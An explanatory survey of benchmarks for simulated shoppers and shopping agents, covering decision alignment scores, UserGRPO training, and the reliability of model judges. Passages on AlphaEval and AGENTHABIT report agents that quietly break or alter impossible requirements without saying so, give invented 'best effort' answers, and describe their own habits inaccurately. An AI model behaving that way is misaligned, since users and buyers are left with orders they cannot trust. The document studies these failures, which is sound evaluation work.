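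The 100% cotton pair in the sweatpants conversation provides a clear test of whether a model fails to use information it has. The researcher could first ask the model whether cotton is usually moisture-wicking, then offer that pair to a persona who requires a moisture-wicking fabric. If the model answers "no" but buys the pair, it has ignored a fact it had just stated correctly. To help confirm the diagnosis, the researcher could run the purchase with and without the rule about cotton. If the model buys the pair only when the rule is absent, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it buys the pair both times, the rule isn't affecting its decision.

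A controlled experiment can test how an agent handles missing information by using three copies of one listing. The first copy has "Moisture-wicking: yes", the second has "Moisture-wicking: no", and the third omits the line. Everything else, including the fibres, stays the same. If the user requires moisture-wicking fabric, a careful agent should buy from the first listing, refuse the second and ask about the third. An agent that buys from the third as readily as from the first is assuming that the fabric is moisture-wicking. Refusing the third without asking is also a mistake, because real listings omit so much that the agent would reject many suitable products.

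The researcher must also decide in advance what the shopper should do if the sales agent doesn't know the answer. Suppose the sweatpants wick moisture but the catalogue doesn't mention it. If the answer key is based on laboratory tests, leaving would count as a mistake, even though it was sensible given what the shopper had heard. A fairer key would have a third label, "cannot tell", for such products, and the researcher would write the right response into the persona. A shopper whose skin reacts badly to certain fabrics should refuse an unknown one, while a shopper who wants trousers for lounging at home might accept the risk, especially if the shop takes returns.

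Asking questions is itself an important skill, because many human customers don't know much about fabrics either. *Beyond expert users* (2026) studies agents that help users work out what they want. In one conversation, the agent explains how cotton, chiffon, linen and stretch fabrics behave, and recommends cotton or a stretch fabric for an everyday dress. The benchmark then adds cotton to the preferences that the simulated user knows it has. A version of SalesSim could leave the fabric rules out of the shopper's prompt, put them in the sales agent's buying guide, and test whether the shopper asks for them.

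A benchmark can also grade the reasons for a purchase. *ShoppingComp* (2025) uses a model judge to check whether an agent's stated reason for choosing a product is factually correct and logically sound. A false or invented detail counts against the reason even if the product is suitable. By this standard, the dress shopper's claim about machine-washing should pass, and its inference from the concealed zip should fail. The judge needs reliable product information too, since it can't verify a claim about viscose from a listing that gives only percentages. The check wouldn't apply to the sweatpants shopper unless the benchmark required it to give a reason before buying.

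## How models scored on CustomerSim, and what training changed

The best models on CustomerSim make a decision that fits the persona in a little under three quarters of conversations. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report overall decision alignment of 0.731 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 0.723 for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's open model Gemma-3 scored 0.417 before training and 0.652 after. Without an "always leave" baseline, these figures are more useful for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

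### The two leading models

An overall score has to combine five product categories, and there are two obvious ways to do it. A plain average gives each category a fifth of the weight. A weighted average counts every persona equally, so laptops, with 27 of the 360 personas, get only 7.5%. Calculating both from the category scores gives a different order from the published one:

| Model | Published overall score | Plain average | Weighted by persona |
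|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.731 | 0.704 | 0.719 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.747 |

Claude's published overall score is the plain average of its category scores. GPT-5.6's overall score matches neither average, and Claude is ahead on both. Either GPT-5.6's overall score or one of its category scores is wrong. If the error is in a single category score, that score would have to be about 0.135 too low to explain the difference.

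Weighting by persona raises both models' scores because it gives more weight to categories, mainly games, where they did better than on laptops. The difference between laptops and those categories works out to about 19 percentage points for Claude and 12 for GPT-5.6.

None of this establishes which model is better, because 360 conversations are too few to separate them. If a model makes the right decision with probability *p* in each of *n* conversations, then:

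> standard error of the score = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* at 0.73 and one conversation for each of the 360 personas, the standard error is 0.023 and the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points. For the difference between two such scores, the margin is about 6.5 points. Comparing the models persona by persona would probably narrow that margin, since both faced the same personas. But the published gap is only 0.8 points, and the recalculated gaps are 1.9 and 2.8.

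For the 27 laptop personas alone, the margin is about 17 points, and a single conversation moves the score by 3.7 points. But the plain average gives those 27 conversations as much weight as the 100 about games. These margins cover only chance variation, not errors in the answer key, which would remain however many times the researchers repeated the test.

### The earlier round

In the first round, on SalesSim, the best score came from an open model. The researchers counted first-turn exits and badly formatted commands for the open models only:

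| Model | Decision alignment | Left in the first turn | Malformed command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.786 | 0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.743 | | |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.592 | 0% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.539 | | |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.517 | 19.0% | 2.5% |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 0.443 | 3.7% | 33.5% |

Gemma-4 leads GPT-5.4 by 4.3 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 4.5 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain here as well. The gap between these two and the rest is much too large to be due to chance. Scores from the two rounds are not on the same scale. For example, Gemma-3 scored 0.592 on SalesSim and 0.417 on CustomerSim.

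### Good decisions that failed, and bad ones that didn't count

The last two columns help to separate bad choices from trouble with the software.

In one SalesSim transcript, a shopper running on Gemma wants an SUV for at most $47,000, with good fuel economy and room for work equipment. The sales agent recommends a Hyundai Tucson plug-in hybrid at $39,730. The shopper writes twice that it will take the car, but never sends the purchase command and then tries to end the conversation. If the Tucson was on the persona's list, this counts as a wrong rejection.

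A shopper running on Qwen made the opposite pair of mistakes. It asked for a coupe under $61,000 in a bright colour, then agreed to take a Honda Accord Hybrid that the sales agent had offered and said was a sedan. When the sales agent explained that it couldn't add the car to the cart itself, the shopper said it would check out, but it sent the command for leaving and bought nothing. If not being a coupe was a dealbreaker and no acceptable car had come up, the formula gives this conversation a 1.

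A shopper can also make a formatting error after a sound decision to leave. One Gemini shopper, playing a man called Francisco, had $730 for a wedding ring, but the cheapest ring the sales agent could find cost $990. The shopper decided to look elsewhere but included extra text in its command to leave, so the conversation continued for several more turns, with the two agents explaining to each other why leaving had been the right choice.

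Subtracting the share of conversations with malformed commands from the failure rate doesn't give the share of bad decisions, because a conversation can contain a malformed command and still end in the right decision. The shopper can resend the command correctly, or fail to buy anything when buying nothing was right. On rings, 77% of Gemma-3's conversations contained a malformed command and 53% ended in the right decision, so at least 30% had both.

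In the first-round figures, one configuration of GLM-4.6V left in the first turn in 37% of its conversations about rings but made the right decision in only 21%, so the scoring program can't have credited every immediate exit. If the program for CustomerSim works the same way, the more favourable reading of Qwen3's result on games is correct.

### Leniency and the seller's influence

A shopper that stays in the conversation and sends its commands correctly can still make poor judgements. Pruksachatkun and colleagues' main criticism is that models are too lenient. Even Gemma-4, the best model in the first round, bought an engagement-style ring sold as a "setting only", meaning without its centre stone. The setting cost $990, which left $90 of the $1,080 budget for the stone. The sales agent had explained that the stone was separate, but the shopper replied that the ring was exactly what it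 was looking for.

The shopper that bought the Pebble watch for hiking, which ran on Gemma, reached that purchase gradually. Its requirements included a long battery life and GPS tracking. The sales agent had also offered to list what to look for in other shops, but the shopper asked for the closest option instead, and they went on to discuss which watch was least unsuitable. The Pebble was the best match because of its long standby time, although its GPS worked only through a phone and its listing mentioned no rugged design. The sales agent repeated both drawbacks and warned against the watch for anyone who needed a real hiking model, but the shopper bought it at once.

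The shopper had switched from screening products to weighing them, the two steps consumer researchers describe. A ranking always has a first place, even when every candidate fails the screen. A shopper could reasonably ask for the closest option to learn what the shop has, as long as it then checks the answer against its dealbreakers.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues also conclude from a set of transcripts that shoppers respond to the seller's tone, with encouragement leading some to buy unsuitable products and discouragement leading others to refuse acceptable ones. In the ring and watch conversations, though, the seller openly told shoppers what was wrong with the product and they bought it anyway, so persuasion is not the obvious explanation. To isolate the effect of tone, a researcher would need to keep the products and facts the same and have the seller present them warmly in one run and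 coolly in another.

The shopper can also influence the seller. A shopper running on Qwen wanted a rugged 13- or 14-inch laptop, and the sales agent correctly replied that the catalogue had no good match. The shopper then asked for a shortlist of rugged models sold elsewhere and filled in the specifications and prices of four of them itself. The sales agent ranked the four using those entries, which neither side checked. The shopper tried to buy the top-ranked model, a Getac B360, which the shop did not stock.

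### Requests that nothing can satisfy

Agents make similar mistakes even without a seller to influence them. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agent products on 94 tasks taken from the work of seven companies. In a typical procurement task, the agent receives a spreadsheet of 2,000 computer boards with specifications and prices, and a written list of requirements, some only implied. A program checks whether the agent's selection meets the requirements at the lowest cost. When the requirements conflicted so that no solution existed, most responses gave an invented "best effort" answer instead of reporting the problem.

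Lu and colleagues consider this especially dangerous in real use. When an agent buys for a company, a purchase order that breaks a constraint looks the same as a valid one until somebody checks it. The best configurations scored 88 out of 100 on procurement overall, but a good average doesn't rule out the problem.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 models are open about such conflicts. Each model attempted 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, three times each. When an agent couldn't meet all the requirements, a model judge labelled whether it explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative, explained the conflict without offering one, quietly changed the request, or appeared to satisfy the request by breaking a requirement without disclosing it.

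Song and colleagues also gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about how they typically behave in this situation. Each model answered ten times, and all 140 answers were that it explains the conflict and offers an alternative. On the tasks themselves, the models did so 43% of the time on average:

| Model | Explained the conflict and offered an alternative |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% |
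| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% |

Some of the remaining cases weren't deceptive, because the agent explained the conflict and stopped there. But Song and colleagues found that Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often gave answers that broke or changed the requirements without making this clear. Their judge is reasonably trustworthy, since it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 84% of cases across all the behaviours in the study. An agent's own description is unreliable, so a company has to give its purchasing agent an impossible order to find out whether it will report one.

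Gemma-4 31B is near the bottom of this table, although it had the highest score on SalesSim. The difference in instructions may explain this. A SalesSim prompt gives the shopper a list of dealbreakers, a rule for applying them, and a command for leaving without buying. An everyday request rarely includes any of these, so the agent has to notice the conflict and decide for itself that it can leave the request unfulfilled. SalesSim is also easier because the shopper can leave without explaining the problem to anyone.

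### How UserGRPO trains a shopper

Pruksachatkun and colleagues developed a training method called UserGRPO to make shoppers follow their personas more closely. The name refers to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. GRPO scores several attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. Applied to shopping, it works like this:

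1. The researchers take a persona from women's clothing, the only category they use for training.
2. The model plays that persona in eight separate conversations with the sales agent. Its wording varies at random, so the conversations go differently.
3. Each conversation receives one overall reward between 0 and 1.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for the eight. It makes everything the shopper wrote in an above-average conversation slightly more likely in future, and everything it wrote in a below-average one slightly less likely.
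5. The process repeats with other personas.

The first round of training took 200 steps and about five and a half hours on two H200 processors. The researchers adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged.

The overall reward is a weighted average of several parts. The most direct part, decision alignment, is either 1 or 0. A model judge scores whether the shopper's reasoning fits its persona and its final decision. A simple classifier, trained on word sequences from human shoppers and from the untrained model, scores how human the language sounds. Smaller rewards encourage correctly formatted commands, short replies and conversations with more turns.

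Suppose the model plays Crystal eight times and buys acceptable jeans in three of the conversations. Its average reward for decision alignment is then 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, 0.484, which gives +1.29 for each success and −0.77 for each failure. If all eight conversations had succeeded, or all eight had failed, the differences would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this part of the reward. The model therefore learns most about decisions from personas it sometimes gets right.

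Using one reward for the whole conversation is simple because nobody has to judge each message, but it doesn't separate good messages from bad ones. If Crystal's shopper asks a sensible question about washing instructions and then buys the $68 pair, training makes both the question and the purchase less likely. This should mostly even out over many conversations, since good questions will appear more often in successful ones.

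The reward for longer conversations reduces a model's incentive to leave immediately. After the first round of training, the shopper never left in its first turn.

### What training improved

In the second round, the published comparison has Gemma-3 rising from 0.417 to 0.652 with UserGRPO, a gain of 23.5 points. This understates the improvement, because the two scores cover different categories. The first includes women's clothing and the second leaves it out, since the model had trained on it. On the four categories not used in training, the plain averages are:

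| Version of Gemma-3 | Average on the four other categories |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.342 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.625 |
| After UserGRPO | 0.652 |

Training raised the model's score by 31 points on a like-for-like basis, far more than chance could produce. The model was trained only on women's clothing but also improved on men's clothing, smartwatches, laptops and games, so it can't simply have memorized which products to buy.

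Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler method, in which a model learns to imitate examples. According to the SalesSim paper, the researchers made the examples by rewriting the shopper's side of conversations about women's clothing to resemble real human dialogues. In the second round, fine-tuning produced a gain about nine tenths as large as UserGRPO's. Each average has a margin of error of about six points, so the 2.7-point difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. The CustomerSim paper also gives two figures for the fine-tuning result, 0.623 in its table and 0.636 in its text.

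Reinforcement learning had seemed to have a much bigger advantage in the first round, where the researchers trained Qwen3-VL. On the five categories not used in training, fine-tuning raised the model's average only from 0.490 to 0.527, compared with 0.655 for UserGRPO. UserGRPO's advantage over plain imitation therefore depends heavily on the model and the version of the benchmark.

Qwen's results also give an idea of what the model learned. Before training, it often left in the first turn. Assuming those exits earned no credit, its success rate in the conversations it stayed in was already much higher than its overall score:

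| Category | Left in the first turn, before training | Score before training | Score in conversations it stayed in | Score after UserGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's clothing | 9% | 54% | 59% | 63% |
| Rings | 0% | 42% | 42% | 51% |
| Smartwatches | 21% | 40% | 51% | 58% |
| Cars | 27% | 55% | 76% | 80% |
| Games | 28% | 54% | 75% | 75% |

In the games category, the whole improvement came from the model staying in the conversation. Averaged over the five categories, staying accounts for about 70% of the gain, and better decisions or better-formatted commands account for the rest. Staying longer is still useful, because a simulated shopper that leaves immediately can't be used to test a sales agent. But it is weaker evidence that the model learned to respect its dealbreakers, and Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that training reduced leniency without removing it.

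Gemma-3 had a different weakness in the first round. It never left in the first turn, but 42% of its conversations contained a malformed command. If it had the same trouble on CustomerSim, learning the correct format may explain part of its 31-point gain. It could also explain why imitation worked so well there, because a command format is easier to copy from examples than good judgement. Song and colleagues found that broader habits are hard to transfer this way. When they fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on records of Claude Opus 5 at work, the similarity between the two models went from 0.604 to 0.601, on a scale where 1 means identical behaviour.

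### The cost of sounding human

A simulated shopper should also talk like a customer. Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared their simulated shoppers with the people in RecQuest, a set of 515 dialogues with an AI that recommends products. People usually open with a general request and reveal their requirements gradually, in informal and often incomplete sentences. As a simulated shopper, GPT-5.4 listed seven or eight criteria in its first message.

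The quickest remedy is a prompt that asks the model to write more like a person, but its effect on decisions varied greatly. On CustomerSim it cut Gemma-3's score from 0.417 to 0.249. Qwen didn't suffer in the same way, although the paper's text and table disagree about its exact result. The first round had a similar split:

| Model on SalesSim | Score without the style prompt | Score with it | Criteria in the first message, without and with the prompt |
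|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 6.1 and about 1.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.443 | 0.223 | 5.3 and 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.517 | 0.614 | 8.3 and 4.0 |

GLM's score fell largely because it left conversations too early or sent malformed commands. With the style prompt, it left in the first turn in 45% of conversations and sent a malformed command in 56%, so almost every conversation had one of the two problems. The instructions about tone seem to have made GLM worse at following those about commands.

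This can't explain Gemma-3's fall, because its malformed commands dropped from 42% to 31%. The fall may be partly due to how much it disclosed. A shopper that opens with one requirement gives the sales agent little to search for, so it is likely to see more unsuitable products and has to refuse more of them. People handle this by mentioning their other requirements as they go, but a lenient shopper may buy before it gets that far. Qwen still gave about four criteria at the start, and with the style prompt it also stopped leaving in the first turn in most categories.

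On the five categories not used in training, the prompt raised Qwen's average score from 0.490 to 0.609, about 70% of the improvement from UserGRPO training. A developer using Qwen could therefore try changing the prompt before paying for reinforcement learning.

UserGRPO improved both style and decisions. The trained Qwen gave 5.7 criteria in its first message instead of 8.3, and its share of complete sentences moved much closer to the human level. The style result deserves some caution, because the classifier that rewarded human-sounding language during training learned from the same collection of human dialogues that the researchers later used to measure style. A fairer test would compare the trained shopper with customers from a different source, such as a real shop's chat records.

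## ShopperBench: grading the search as well as the purchase

Decision alignment depends only on which products the sales agent recommends and what the shopper finally does. Ling and colleagues' ShopperBench also grades how the shopper reaches that decision. It adds personas to shopping tasks from WebShop's simulated store. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) describes ShopperBench as a two-agent interaction shaped by a persona profile.

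Each task has four parts:

- **Persona:** the type of shopper, such as a price-conscious planner.
- **Instruction:** what the shopper should buy.
- **Goal facets:** the separate requirements that the purchase should meet.
- **Environment:** the store in which the agent acts.

ShopperBench has three measures of persona adherence. Persona Fidelity measures how well the agent's behaviour fits the persona, Persona-Query Alignment measures how well its searches fit the persona, and Path Consistency measures whether its steps stay consistent.

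### Two shopping trips

Suppose a price-conscious planner needs one of the four backpacks from the earlier example. It must hold a 16-inch laptop and cost no more than $80. The table shows two possible trips, with the verdicts that a model judge might plausibly give:

| | First trip | Second trip |
|---|---|---|
| Search | "best value laptop backpack under $80" | "premium designer backpack" |
| Pages opened | B ($75), A ($60), C ($50) | D ($95), A ($60) |
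| Purchase | C, which can't hold the laptop | A, which meets both requirements |
| Persona Fidelity | High, because it looks for a low price | Mixed, because it looks at luxury bags but buys a cheap one |
| Persona-Query Alignment | High | Low |
| Path Consistency | High, because it compares three prices and takes the lowest | Low, because it switches abruptly from luxury to economy |
| Answer key | Fail | Pass |

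A real customer would much prefer the second trip, which ends with a usable bag. But if a shop tested its search page on simulated bargain hunters, the second trip would be misleading, because few bargain hunters search for designer bags. Checking the purchase against an answer key wouldn't reveal that problem.

A careful judge might mark the first trip down for forgetting the laptop, but the agent was thrifty throughout, which matches the persona. Checking the purchase against the goal facets would catch the mistake. Averaging that zero with three perfect scores would hide it, because the result would be 75% even though the bag is useless.

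### Orange's simulated phone buyers

*Evaluating Conversational Agents with Persona-driven User Simulations based on Large Language Models* (Gromada, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) relied on rating scales to test SalesBot 2.0, a sales agent for phones, service plans and accessories. The researchers, who work for the telecoms company Orange, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100 personas resembling Orange's customers in Poland. Each persona came in four versions, combining high or low assertiveness with precise or vague needs. Gemini 1.5 Flash played these customers in 5,200 conversations with 13 configurations of the sales agent, which cost about $70 in total.

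The instructions separate dealbreakers from preferences. One customer, a pharmacy owner called Barbara, needs a Samsung S23+ with 256GB of storage and certain security features. The most demanding version of her instructions sets a budget of at most 300 złoty a month, marked "strict". Device insurance and cloud backup are optional.

Gromada and colleagues rated the simulated shopper from 1 to 5 on three scales: persona compliance (whether it matches the customer's characteristics), goal compliance (whether it pursues the assigned objective) and scenario compliance (whether it follows the details of the conversation scenario). Barbara's budget and the phone features she considers essential are part of the scenario, so scenario compliance comes closest to decision alignment. But the study left out goal achievement, and none of its scores directly shows whether Barbara ended up with a phone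 that met her requirements.

### A judge that always answers 5

Three team members who hadn't worked on the system rated 104 of the conversations, which covered only two of the 100 personas. Fifteen models rated the same conversations using the same instructions. The first, second and fourth rows below come from the study, and the other two follow from its published figures:

| | Persona | Goal | Scenario |
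|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 4.89 | 4.76 | 4.45 |
| How often two people gave the same rating | 82% | 77% | 53% |
| How often they would agree by chance | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| Average error of the best model judge | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Average error of always answering 5 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

The human raters gave persona compliance a 5 in 89.4% of cases and a 4 in 9.9%. They agreed with each other 82% of the time, barely more than the roughly 81% expected from two people assigning ratings at random in those proportions (0.894² + 0.099²). Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.05. Gromada and colleagues prefer the raw percentages because alpha is unreliable when almost every rating is at the top of the scale. They are right about why alpha is so low, but we can't tell from the raw percentages whether the raters would recognize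 a shopper who was out of character.

The model judges have the same problem. A program that always answered 5 would match the best model on persona and goal compliance and come within 0.01 of it on scenario compliance. Gromada and colleagues chose an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, to rate all 5,200 conversations. That model's average errors were 0.23, 0.26 and 0.55, so always answering 5 would be at least as accurate on every scale.

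The chosen model rated scenario compliance below 4 in only 0.23% of conversations, while 9.9% of the human ratings in the smaller sample were 3 or lower. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model missed many lapses.

The simulated shopper may still have played its part well, as the human ratings suggest for two personas. A researcher could test whether the judges detect a bad performance by planting known errors, such as a conversation in which Barbara accepts a plan at 450 złoty. The judges did show some skill in rating the customer's satisfaction with the sales agent, where the human ratings varied more. The rank correlation between model and human ratings on that question ranged from 0.55 to 0.82.

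### When giving in is part of the role

The study also shows why a wrong purchase isn't always a failure of role-play. In one example, a shopper called Jakub wants a phone with at least 1TB of storage. An assertive Jakub turns down a phone with less, while a more compliant one says it seems okay anyway. If the storage was a dealbreaker, CustomerSim would count buying that phone as a wrong acceptance, but buying it may be what the compliant Jakub should do.

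Barbara's less assertive version likewise has a budget of "around" 300 złoty, which she could adjust for better features. An answer key can allow for this only if its makers decide how much more she would spend. A judge can consider the whole conversation, including how good the features were and how hard the sales agent pushed. This flexibility doesn't excuse an agent shopping on a user's behalf, since a user who asks for 1TB gains nothing from an agent that gives in easily.

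Compliance is one of the harder traits to judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings by people and by a group of models on 300 samples of model behaviour. The correlation between the two was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Agreement improved substantially when the ratings were averaged for each model, so model judges may be useful for comparing models even when their ratings of single conversations are unreliable.

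### Specific questions and vague ones

Model judges agree with people much more closely when the task is divided into specific requirements. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of personalized phone agents, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 runs. *Shopping Companion* (2026) reports about 95% agreement between a GPT-5 judge and the human consensus on shopping tasks. Five judges all ranked the same agent first, although GPT-5 put its success rate at 64.5% and Qwen3-Max at 59%.

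Broad ratings are less dependable. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a judge scoring role-play dialogues on a five-point scale came within one point of a human annotator 94% of the time but gave the same score only 64% of the time. A one-point difference would cover most of the range that Gromada and colleagues' raters used.

Judging is also harder when a poor performance is plausible. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026), models rated how well replies fitted a personality. GPT-5.4 ranked the right match first 97% of the time when the alternative was a persona with the opposite trait, but about 45% of the time when there were two alternatives involving different traits. A random ranking without ties would be right 33% of the time in the second case.

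Part of that drop comes from the rating scale. GPT-5.4 gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues counted a tie for first place as a failure. Their own method uses separate questions about the reply's aims, its attitude to the other person and its style, then combines the model's probabilities into a finer score. This method succeeded 68% of the time with Qwen2.5, a much older open model. But when they compared replies in pairs and gave half credit for ties, the two methods scored almost the same, at 81% and 79%. The separate questions still helped Qwen2.5, which scored 72% on the same pairs with an ordinary rating.

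A shopping judge can also overlook the persona altogether. *PACEShop* (Lyu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a standard judge approves a shopping assistant's response even though it conflicts with the customer's preference about Nike. To test for this error, Lyu and colleagues kept a response the same and swapped the persona for one that made the response unsuitable. Two standard judge prompts scored 0.12 and 0.17 out of 1 at identifying the persona as the source of the problem, and the prompt they designed scored 0.32. All three prompts scored about 0.73 or 0.74 at telling good responses from bad ones in general, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a judge checks the persona.

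Such oversights are more likely to matter when the role-play is fluent. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that the style prompt that lowered Gemma-3's decision alignment also made its language more human. The prompt reduced the number of criteria in the first message from 5.2 to 1.8, compared with about 3 for people, and made the sentences less formal. A judge that rewarded natural conversation could therefore give a higher score to the version that made worse purchases. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) also distinguishes talking like a customer from deciding like one.

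### Checking the route with fixed rules

Some of the steps leading to a purchase can be graded without a judge. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde built a store in which each simulated customer has a hidden list of products to buy and a schedule for mentioning them. The agent being tested acts as the store's assistant, and the software records every search and change to the cart. A program can then tell whether a search failed to find a product the customer had already requested or the customer hadn't mentioned it yet.

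| Question | How they settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the cart contain exactly the right products? | Fixed rule |
| Did a search find a product the customer had requested? | Fixed rule |
| Did the agent do what it said it had done? | A model extracts the claim, and a rule checks it against the log |
| Does the catalogue support the agent's description of a product? | Model judge |

These records can show why an agent failed. Qwen3-30B ran out of turns in 63% of its conversations, often because it hadn't taken the steps needed to complete the cart. It also made the fewest tool calls of the eight agents tested, so a low number of calls doesn't necessarily mean an agent is efficient.

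Scores on the remaining questions still depend on the choice of judge. When Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde had two models grade the same 300 conversations, the models' scores correlated at 0.92 for whether the agent used the right tools, but only 0.49 for how well it handled clarifying questions. The researchers didn't compare either model's scores with human ratings, so even the higher correlation could partly reflect shared mistakes.

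Grading by fixed rules also produces errors. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic grading with expert verdicts on more than 1,300 runs by web agents and found that rules often rejected valid runs. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's store has a related limitation. Each customer wants one exact cart, so the store, unlike CustomerSim's lists, can't represent someone who would be happy with either of two backpacks.

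For the price-conscious planner, a program could check whether the agent compared at least two prices and whether its purchase met both requirements. The program shouldn't automatically penalize the agent for opening the page of a $95 bag, since a careful planner might do that to compare features. A judge could decide whether opening the page made sense, but buying bag C would still fail under the laptop rule.

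## EComAgentBench, ShopSimulator and RealWorldShop: preferences the agent must find and keep track of

CustomerSim's shopper receives all its dealbreakers before the conversation starts, which seldom happens when an agent shops for a real person. Someone who asks for a phone charger may not mention that they want a black one, because that is already in their shop profile, or that they avoid badly rated products, because nobody has asked. They may also change their mind halfway through. An agent can therefore follow everything it was told and still buy the wrong product, and a score for the final purchase won't distinguish this from ignoring an instruction.

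### EComAgentBench: the query, the profile and the answers to questions

Du and colleagues, who work at the shopping platform Shopee, published their benchmark in June 2026. It has 662 tasks and a catalogue of 3.7 million Amazon products. For each task, the researchers take about ten features of a target product and put roughly six in the customer's opening query, two in a saved profile and two in scripted answers to the agent's questions. The agent must call one tool to read the profile and another to ask the customer a question. It can make up to 100 tool calls and ask up to ten questions, and it must finish by recommending exactly one product. Every request has a solution, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would decline to buy when nothing fits.

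A simple program plays the customer. Each requirement in the script has a list of seven to ten trigger words and one fixed answer. If the agent's question contains a trigger word, the program gives that answer. Otherwise the customer replies that they aren't sure and asks the agent to be more specific. The same question always gets the same reply, which makes runs easy to compare, but a sensible question doesn't get the answer if it contains no trigger word. Du and colleagues checked 651 questions that were clearly aimed at a requirement the agent hadn't yet learned, and 24 of them (3.7%) didn't get the answer.

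The rubric uses six kinds of check:

- an exact attribute, such as the colour black
- a number, such as an average rating of at least 3.5 stars
- the type of product named in the title
- a feature the product must not have
- a total price within the budget after vouchers
- an opinion that must appear in the reviews

Each check also has a label showing whether the requirement came from the query, the profile or an answer. An agent passes if it recommends the target product or any other product that passes every check. All ten or so requirements therefore work as dealbreakers, including one listed in the profile as a "color preference". The agent's prompt does include a warning that missing a single attribute fails the whole task.

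### One task: a wireless charger

In one task, the customer wants a wireless charger, and the rubric has 12 checks:

| Source | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Query | A wireless charger; fits the Google LG Nexus4; "2-COIN" operating system; sits on a table; micro-USB connector; a fixed set of features including fast charging; reviews say it charges a phone standing up or lying down; reviews say the angle is adjustable |
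| Profile | Works with smartphones; black |
| Answers to questions | Average rating of at least 3.5 stars; USB connectivity |

The query asks for an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", and the agent has to work out that this means micro-USB. The "2-COIN" operating system looks like a mistake in the Amazon listing. Du and colleagues keep such values so that each check matches the catalogue. But no real customer would ask for one, and such an odd phrase can help an agent recognize the target.

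GPT-5.4 solved the task in 32 calls. It read the profile and then asked the customer five questions. The first four were whether the trapezoidal connector was micro-USB, whether the charger should use micro-USB or USB-C, whether black was essential or only preferred, and whether the customer wanted a stand. None of these got a useful answer. A careful delegate should ask the question about black, but the script had no answer for it. The fifth question was whether reviews had to mention charging in both positions. "Reviews" is a trigger word for the minimum rating, so the customer replied that the charger should average at least 3.5 stars.

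The agent then found a charger that matched the query, confirmed its rating of 3.7, searched its reviews and recommended it. The charger passed all 12 checks, although the agent never learned that the customer needed USB connectivity. The other requirements had led the agent to the target product, which also had USB connectivity. An agent can therefore pass a check labelled as an answer to a question without having asked the question.

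### Results by model and source

The table gives each model's accuracy, the share of requirements it satisfied from each source, and the average number of questions it asked per task:

| Model | Accuracy | Query | Profile | Answers | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 0.5 |
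| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 2.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 asked the customer a question in at most a fifth of tasks, yet it satisfied 68.6% of the requirements that customers reveal only when asked. Even if it satisfied all of them in the tasks where it did ask, it must have satisfied about 61% in the rest without being told them. An agent that identifies the target product from the query and profile also satisfies the remaining requirements, even if it never asks about them.

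Claude's scores are also lower because it made no recommendation in 15% of tasks. If those tasks were scored as failing every check, then in the tasks it finished, Claude met about 95% of query requirements, 86% of profile requirements and 81% of the others. GPT-5.4, which finished almost every task, met about 89%, 70% and 71%.

Every model did better on requirements in the query than on those in the profile or the scripted answers. Du and colleagues note that almost every model reads the profile, and conclude that models have trouble using the information rather than finding it. This is convincing for the profile, although an agent might reasonably read "color preference" as optional. It doesn't explain failures on the scripted answers. Claude and Kimi seldom asked questions, though their prompt told them to, so they usually hadn't learned those requirements. GPT-5.4 asked in every task,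 but it could ask several questions and still miss a requirement, as in the charger task.

### Requirements in indirect wording

An *implicit requirement*, in this benchmark, is one that the query describes indirectly, like the trapezoidal connector. The more of these a query contains, the worse the seven models do on average:

| Implicit requirements in the query | Tasks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
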